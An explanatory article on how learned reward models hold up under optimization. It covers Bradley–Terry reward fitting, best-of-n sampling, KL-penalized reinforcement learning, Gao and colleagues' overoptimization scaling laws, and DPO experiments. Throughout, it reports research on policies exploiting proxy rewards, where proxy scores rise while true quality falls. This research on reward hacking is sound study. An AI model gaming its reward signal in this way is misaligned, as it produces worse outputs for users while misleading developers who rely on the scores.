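# How learned reward signals hold up under increasing optimization pressure

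## Reward models, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

A learned reward signal is a score that one trained model assigns to the outputs of another. Developers of language models use such scores to improve qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. They may train a model until its outputs score higher, or leave the model unchanged, generate many outputs and keep the one with the best score. The score is an estimate fitted to a limited set of examples, and it contains errors. Some optimization against it usually helps, but too much can produce outputs that score very well and are worse than before, which researchers call overoptimization.

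### Why developers learn a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that larger rewards become more likely. The rules of a board game can supply this number, but most useful tasks have no such rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write the goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often rewards behavior that fits the function but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. People can recognize a good result even when they cannot define or demonstrate one, but scoring every attempt would take far too much of their time, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

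"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" fitted a reward model to a modest number of human judgments and used it to score the system's behavior. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. They judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

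Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They started with a language model that they had already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They had people compare pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and trained the language model to score well on that reward model. This is the basic recipe of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The comparisons are noisy even when people make them carefully. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

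### From comparisons to a score

To turn choices into numbers, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each output y a score r(y) and assumes that the probability of a person preferring B to A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Suppose summary A scores 1 and summary B scores 2. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose B about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would raise that to about 95%, and a gap of zero would lower it to 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how likely each player is to win.

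Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from people's choices. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the data, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If the labeler picks B in the example, the loss is 0.31 and the adjustment is slight. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 1.31 and a larger adjustment moves the two scores closer together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

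Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, rather than treating the raw score as an amount of quality. The formula also implies that labelers' error rate falls toward zero as the gap between two scores grows, but real people still make mistakes at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

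### Classifiers and judges

Some learned rewards come from classifiers trained on individually labeled outputs rather than comparisons. The labels might be "correct" and "incorrect", and the reward is the probability the classifier assigns to the desired label. In mathematics, outcome reward models are trained on solutions labeled by whether the final answer was right, and process reward models on labels for each step of the reasoning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that such training doesn't need pairs of solutions. The resulting probability may be more meaningful than a Bradley–Terry score on outputs like those in the training data, but on unfamiliar outputs, a probability of 0.99 is as much an extrapolation as a high score from any other reward model.

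A judge is a general-purpose language model that grades outputs according to written instructions on what to value. The instructions may be a constitution, meaning a set of general principles that apply to every prompt, or a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that developers often write for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some items can be checked almost mechanically (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), while others, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity, require considerable interpretation. Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost, which Lambert puts at less than a cent per label in 2026, compared with a dollar or more for a human preference label. As a rule of thumb, he treats human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but biased.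 This matters under optimization because averaging over many labels tends to cancel random errors but not a consistent bias.

### Two ways of optimizing a fixed score

The model whose outputs the developer wants to improve is called the policy, and the same model before any optimization is the reference policy.

Best-of-n sampling needs no training. The developer draws n outputs for one prompt from the reference policy, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. To continue the example, suppose the reference policy writes only summary A, with probability 0.8, or summary B, with probability 0.2, and B scores higher. A single draw gives B 20% of the time. With four draws, the developer keeps B unless all four are A, so the probability of keeping B is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With sixteen draws, it rises to 97%. Because the model doesn't change, the developer has to generate the extra samples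 again for every prompt.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy itself to produce high-scoring outputs. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The adjusted policy then writes the next batch. The reward model usually scores each output only once, at the end, and the output does not affect which prompt comes next. This makes the setting simpler than the games and robots for which researchers first developed these methods. The main difference from best-of-n sampling is where the search takes place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-n sampling as searching close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts where the previous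 step ended.

In both procedures, as described here, the reward model is finished before optimization starts, so its weaknesses are not corrected during optimization. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model while their system trained, and they found that this prevented the system from exploiting weaknesses in the score.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

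*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if a policy is trained only to maximize reward, the optimal policy places all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or divides it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the score were perfectly accurate, so the loss of variety is a separate problem from errors in the reward.

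The usual response is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimized policy gives to output y, and π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If optimization moves the summarizer from 80% A and 20% B to an even split, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats. A policy that always writes B is log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats away, and an unchanged policy is at zero. Although practitioners often speak of "KL distance", the order matters: exchanging the two policies in the even-split case gives 0.19. In the order used here, the divergence grows large when the new policy favors outputs that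 the reference policy would rarely produce. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice developers sample outputs from the current policy and average the log ratio.

The KL-regularized objective is the average reward minus this divergence, multiplied by a weight β:

maximize E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the extra term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs from straying too far from those that the reward model saw in training. Whether it succeeds in protecting quality is a matter for experiment. What it does to the optimum is a matter of algebra. The best policy under this objective is

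π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the optimum is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the total rescaled.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that π* maximizes the objective. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The policy does not affect log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. Control theorists had this result in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

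In the example, where B scores one point more than A, the formula gives these policies:

| β | Probability of B | Average score | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 1.27 |
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Lowering β raises the score, but each further gain requires more divergence. The first 0.2 points took 0.11 nats and the last 0.07 took about 0.34. Under the formula, an output that the reference policy would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only differences in reward matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The solution exists only if the average of exp(r(y)/β)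 under the reference policy is finite, which is always true for bounded scores but can fail for unbounded ones.

Training does not reach this optimum exactly. Computing Z would require scoring every possible output, so developers instead adjust the model gradually toward π*, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms optimize approximations of the objective. The paper also observes that the objective has the same form whether r comes from human preferences or a correctness check. That form does not depend on whether r is accurate, either.

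### Proxy, true and gold reward

The proxy reward is the learned score that the procedure optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that the designers want but usually cannot observe directly. Ideally, researchers would measure the distance between the two by asking people about the outputs at every stage of optimization. Gao and colleagues explain that this is rarely practical because human labels are expensive, the effects are small enough that each measurement needs many labels, and tracing a curve takes many measurements.

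The researchers therefore used a large reward model instead of people as the ground truth, and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Because scoring an output with the gold model takes almost no time or money, experimenters can track both rewards throughout optimization. Christiano and colleagues had used a simpler synthetic labeler, which always chose the clip with the higher reward in the underlying game or robotics task.

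Substituting a gold model for human judges makes the experiments possible, but it also makes the labels more consistent than human ones. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' study always marked the output it scored higher as the better one, whereas the human labelers and researchers in the summarization work disagreed on roughly a quarter of their comparisons. The gold model is also a reward model fitted to human judgments, with the same basic architecture as the proxies, and may share some of their errors. A fall in gold reward shows that the policy has exploited a difference between the proxy and the gold model that labeled its training data, but human evaluation is needed to check whether people would see the same fall in quality.

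The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert quotes his 1975 remark, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once someone relies on it as a means of control. For learned rewards, the regularity is the correlation between proxy and true reward across the reference policy's ordinary outputs. An experimenter can increase the optimization pressure by holding the starting model and the score fixed while drawing more samples, training for more steps or lowering β. This should raise the proxy reward, which the procedure is designed to do, so the question is how the true reward changes.

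## What counts as more optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard a procedure pushes a fixed starting model toward high scores on a fixed proxy. Capability is what a model can do on the task, whether or not anyone is optimizing a score. The two are easy to confuse because increasing either usually raises the proxy reward. For example, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 256 summaries instead of 16 increases only the pressure, while one who switches to a better summarizer and still draws 16 increases only the capability.

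Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes ranking all possible outcomes by preference and measuring optimization by the share that are at least as good as the outcome achieved. The smaller the share, the stronger the optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, assumes a default distribution, which describes what happens if nobody acts. For a language model, the reference policy can serve as the default and the proxy reward can supply the ranking. In practice, researchers use cruder measures: the number of samples, the number of training steps, the KL divergence and the proxy reward gained.

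### Samples and training steps

In best-of-n sampling, n is the obvious measure of optimization pressure. The developer sets it exactly, and it is simply related to Yudkowsky's share. If no two outputs tie, an average of 1/(n+1) of the reference policy's outputs would score higher than the winner, which is 20% for four samples and 0.1% for a thousand. But n does not measure how much the outputs have changed. The summarizer from the earlier example, which writes only A or B, already produces B 97% of the time at n = 16, so raising n by thousands can add at most three percentage points.

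Extra samples can also bring in extra information. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* discusses WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions. Choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

Training steps put the checkpoints of a single run in order, but the same number of steps can amount to much more pressure in one laboratory's setup than in another's. The effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and any limit the algorithm places on each update. PPO, for example, discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version, which slows its drift from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, divergence from the original policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

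### The KL divergence of best-of-n

KL divergence describes the optimized policy rather than the procedure that produced it, so researchers can calculate it for either method. For best-of-n there is a short formula. Let u be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1, when the reference policy's outputs are ranked by proxy reward. Ordinary outputs fall evenly across that range. The winner falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density at u is n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over winners, or log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u). That last average equals −1/n, which gives

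KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have used it as the exact value. The derivation above treats percentiles as continuous, as if no single output had a noticeable probability. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

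The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below one. For n = 1,000, every output must be much rarer than one in a million. Long answers often meet this condition, but short ones such as "yes" and "no" don't. Ties in the score also make the formula inaccurate. If a checker marks outputs only as correct or incorrect, and a quarter of ordinary outputs are correct, best-of-n can never move more than log 4, or 1.39 nats, from the original distribution, because the most it can do is always return a correct output.

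| Samples n | Average share of reference outputs that beat the winner, without ties | Formula (nats) | True KL for the A/B summarizer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 5.9% | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 4.55 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 5.91 | 1.61 |
| 60,000 | 0.0017% | 10.0 | 1.61 |

The summarizer's divergence stops rising at 1.61 nats because by then it always writes B. Where the formula holds, doubling n adds about 0.69 nats when n is large. Gao and colleagues went from 1,000 samples to 60,000, which added only about four nats.

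### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with the highest average reward that any policy could attain at each KL divergence. They estimated this limit from 10,000 samples per prompt, using the optimal-policy formula given earlier. They tested a one-billion-parameter model on summarizing Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model on responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit at every n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt, fell far below it, even though the researchers searched extensively for good training settings and reported the best runs.

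A KL-constrained objective does not itself require this gap. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) studied an idealized model whose reward is a sum over adjacent parts of the output. The divergence per token between best-of-n and the ideal KL-constrained policy shrinks to zero as outputs grow longer, provided n grows exponentially with their length. The gap in practice therefore probably arises because reinforcement learning algorithms search for that policy through many updates based on limited samples.

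A policy can also change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with a certain greeting, and training happens to raise that to 100%. That change alone adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, of KL divergence from the reference, slightly more than best-of-256 sampling does. If the greeting doesn't affect the reward model's score, the policy has moved this far without being optimized for reward.

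An important change in behavior can also add little KL divergence. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the policy now always gives a harmful answer that the reference policy gave 1% of the time. Averaged over all prompts, this adds less than 0.005 nats, yet it could matter more than anything else that training did. For both reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms.

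Even runs of the same algorithm can reach the same reward at different KL divergences. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with different values of the KL penalty weight β. With a larger β, the model reached the same training reward at a lower divergence. KL works best as a measure of optimization pressure along a single training curve, with the algorithm and its settings held fixed.

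### Proxy reward gained

The proxy reward gained is the optimized policy's average proxy score minus the reference policy's. It measures progress on the quantity being optimized and isn't inflated by changes to the policy that don't affect the score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Proxy reward gained is a better measure than KL divergence for comparing the two methods on one fixed reward model.

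The proxy reward works less well as a measure of optimization pressure across reward models, because their raw scores are not comparable. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxies to fit a set of validation labels. The measure also works poorly when scores have a ceiling. Once a classifier gives nearly every output 0.99, further training can keep changing the policy while the score barely rises. Even when the proxy reward does rise, the outputs may not have improved.

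### How many samples a trained model is worth

Another way to compare training with sampling is to count how many samples from the original model are needed to match one output from the trained model. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, calls this number the exchange rate and measures it for image generation. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained model was a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on an automatic reward. The reward uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects, counts, colors and positions. The study did not alter either model.

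Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts and counted an image as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. The exchange rate N* is the smallest N at which the best of N images from the base model is correct as often as a single image from the trained model. N* depends on how the best image is picked, so Bhatnagar compared a "perfect picker", which always finds a correct image if there is one, with pickers that a developer could use in practice.

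A single base-model image was correct for 41.2% of prompts, and a single trained-model image for 68.0%. With the perfect picker, the base model needed 7.5 images (N*, 95% confidence interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match one trained-model image. With a vision-language model as the picker, the base model didn't catch up within the tested range. The best of 16 base images was correct for 58.8% of prompts, and the best of 32 for 60.3%. The base model also fell short with the training reward as the picker. On the 258 prompts that this reward could score, the best of 16 was correct 43.2% of the time, compared with 54.6% for one trained-model image. People who judged the vision-language model's picks also preferred the trained model overall, though by a smaller margin than the combined automatic judges did.

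These averages combine two very different results. On the 319 prompts that did not specify a position, a person looking through three base images found a correct one for 76.2% of prompts, and one trained-model image was correct for 75.9%. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as a request for one object to the left of another, eight base images included a correct one for only 51.9% of prompts, while a single trained-model image was correct for 92.4%. People viewed the base images one after another, which may have favored the base model somewhat, but the difference on position prompts is too large for that to matter.

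Bhatnagar then looked for prompts that only one model solved within 128 attempts. The trained model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3, or 5 after the reviewers agreed on rules for ambiguous images. Given 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Training had mostly made rare successes common, but for some prompts no practical amount of sampling would have replaced it.

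The choice between best-of-16 and training also depends on the number of prompts. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image with a trained model, so the trained model saves enough compute to offset every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. Since Bhatnagar used finished public models, the study does not show how the trade-off between training and sampling changes as training continues.

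In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write code that draws pictures, using a learned score for how well each picture matched its description. They then drew N samples each from early and late checkpoints and compared the best scores. The late checkpoints' lead shrank as N grew, and by extrapolation it would vanish between one million and 100 million samples. This figure isn't comparable to Bhatnagar's N* of 7.5, because here both models get N attempts. Chen and colleagues compare it with earlier work on mathematics, where the original model caught up after 100 to 1,000 samples, so the number of samples that training is worth varies greatly by task.

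### When the model changes too

Long training makes optimization pressure hard to distinguish from capability, because the model is also learning. Researchers often separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses pass@1 to measure ordinary performance and pass@256 as a working test of the limits of a model's reasoning. In most of this research, the reward is for answers that a program can check, so errors in a learned reward do not complicate the question.

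*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds no new reasoning ability. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed many attempts per problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a possible explanation, using a mathematical model in which training shifts probability among solution strategies that many problems share. Favoring a strategy that usually works leaves less probability for others, including some that a few problems require.

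The claim that training never adds capability is too strong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. The effect also depends on the starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 when it followed training on worked solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that a crossover at large k reflects how training moved probability between problems, rather than an absolute ceiling on the original model.

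Further training against the same score adds pressure in all of these cases. Capability has also grown if the policy now solves problems that the reference policy would not solve in any realistic number of attempts. The reference policy must remain the original model, because measuring from the trained checkpoint resets the KL divergence to zero without removing any exploits the policy has already learned.

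Letting a model reason longer before it answers does not by itself add optimization pressure. If its parameters stay the same and nobody uses the proxy to choose among its answers, any improvement is a gain in capability. Pressure grows only if the model uses the extra reasoning to search for a high score, for instance by drafting several answers and submitting the one that the reward model scores highest. During reinforcement learning, capability and pressure may both grow, since a policy with more room to reason may find better answers and also better ways to exploit the reward. Neither is guaranteed, however. When Chen and colleagues trained their drawing model with and without written reasoning, for 750 steps on the same reward, the results were nearly the same.

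A larger model is more capable before any optimization begins. Best-of-16 selects the top-scoring of 16 outputs whatever the model's size, so by this measure the pressure is the same, though the larger model's winning output will usually be better. Training steps are less comparable across sizes, because the larger of the two policies that Gao and colleagues tested moved less in KL divergence over the same number of steps. If a developer trains a larger model for longer, both capability and pressure increase, and the developer cannot separate their effects from the final score alone.

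## Measured curves of true reward against optimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of how gold reward changes as optimization pressure increases. On average it rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Later experiments on other models and training methods have mostly found the same rise and fall, although in some the gold reward leveled off instead of falling.

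### The original experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. It labeled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 of these for testing and fitted the proxies to the rest. The proxies were reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

The policy in most experiments was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human-written demonstrations. The researchers optimized it by best-of-n sampling, with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, and separately by PPO without a KL penalty. They reported the gold reward as a gain over the starting policy, after scaling gold scores to a variance of one.

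The paper lists the winning answers to one prompt as n grows, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water.

| Samples n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A sentence about tornadoes | 0.90 | −0.34 |
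| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Drawing more samples can only raise the highest proxy score, but the gold score jumps up and down. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, doubling every shift in probability roughly quadruples the divergence, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the average gold reward R:

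Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first. The gain αd grows in proportion to distance, while the loss βd² grows in proportion to the divergence, so the loss eventually catches up with the gain.

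The peak is where the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives this curve:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Samples n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
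| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak, with the gold reward within 4% of its maximum anywhere between 150 and 22,000 samples. A developer who stops at 150 therefore loses little reward and saves most of the computation. With these values, it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt to lose the entire gain.

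For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β times d. The gain disappears at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak and 7.4 times the divergence there. Because β is inside an exponential, a small reduction in it can move the peak much further out. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. The same change in the best-of-n formula moves the peak only from 1 nat to about 1.6.

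The researchers found both formulas by trying various forms and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because they had already seen the later data when they chose its form, although they fitted it only to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grew roughly in proportion to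 d but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models held up better. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Because the peak's location depends exponentially on β, a larger proxy allowed much more optimization before the gold reward began to fall. The trends were regular enough to predict the best attainable gold reward for a given size, but they don't extend to the smallest models. The researchers left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they had barely learned to tell better answers from worse ones.

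Proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them barely improved the gold reward. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The models therefore needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training time. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons, but this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be peculiar to their setup. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this effect, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed one.

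The size of the policy made little difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They suggest that a larger policy may imitate the human demonstrations more accurately without optimizing any harder against the reward model. They tested only two sizes, and not all later experiments have produced the same result.

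### The same curves against proxy reward

The gold reward curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL divergence. Early on, though, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later it overtakes best-of-n and reaches a higher peak.

Best-of-n therefore uses less KL divergence, but in this experiment reinforcement learning would have given a better result if stopped at the right moment. Finding that moment requires some measure of quality other than the proxy reward, which is still rising when the gold reward peaks.

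### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the rearranged formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to treat the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward model. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where β is again the penalty weight.

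DPO puts these implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. Let m be the implicit reward of the answer people preferred minus that of the answer they rejected. The constant cancels in this difference, and training adjusts the policy to reduce −log(1/(1 + exp(−m))), the same loss developers use to fit an ordinary reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, that differ only in the loss. IPO uses (m − 1)², which penalizes a margin m above 1 as well as one below it. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. The DPO loss never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers it.

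Each experiment trained a model from Pythia, an open family of language models, on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The models had 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, and each combination of model and method was run with seven penalty weights. At several points in training, GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the share of comparisons the policy won was used in place of gold reward.

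For DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under the weakest penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, or after about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and declined less, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a different dataset. Each win rate is based on 256 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points, and small differences between neighboring checkpoints mean little.

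Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they do not favor the logarithmic form used for reinforcement learning.

DPO also differs from the original experiment in that its implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, although the comparisons stay fixed. The decline therefore resembles ordinary overfitting as much as the exploitation of a finished reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. This can be reconciled with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because a larger policy trained with DPO is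 also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in Gao and colleagues' experiments as well.

### Newer models: where the curve falls and where it flattens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the summarization experiment on Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A gold reward model both labeled the training comparisons and judged the results. Under a weak penalty, the win rates of DPO and most of its existing variants peaked after 30–40% of the data, then fell while the KL divergence kept growing.

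The clearest recent downturn in a separately trained score comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and used it as the gold judge. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts. Some gave only a verdict, while the "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. During training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge chose between them, and the policy learned from the choice by DPO. The judge stayed fixed, unlike an implicit reward.

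With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a Thinking judge of the same size, the gold rating peaked at step 320. Between then and step 460, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Both are Elo ratings, but the two judges' scales are not comparable. On the gold scale, a drop of about 300 points means the final policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the step-320 policy.

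A drop of that size is unlikely to be noise, but smaller ones could be. In the same run, the gold rating moved by about 75 points between steps 450 and 460. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish under Thinking judges and 60 under verdict-only judges. Some of that loss is an artifact, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the last one even if the true rating stays constant.

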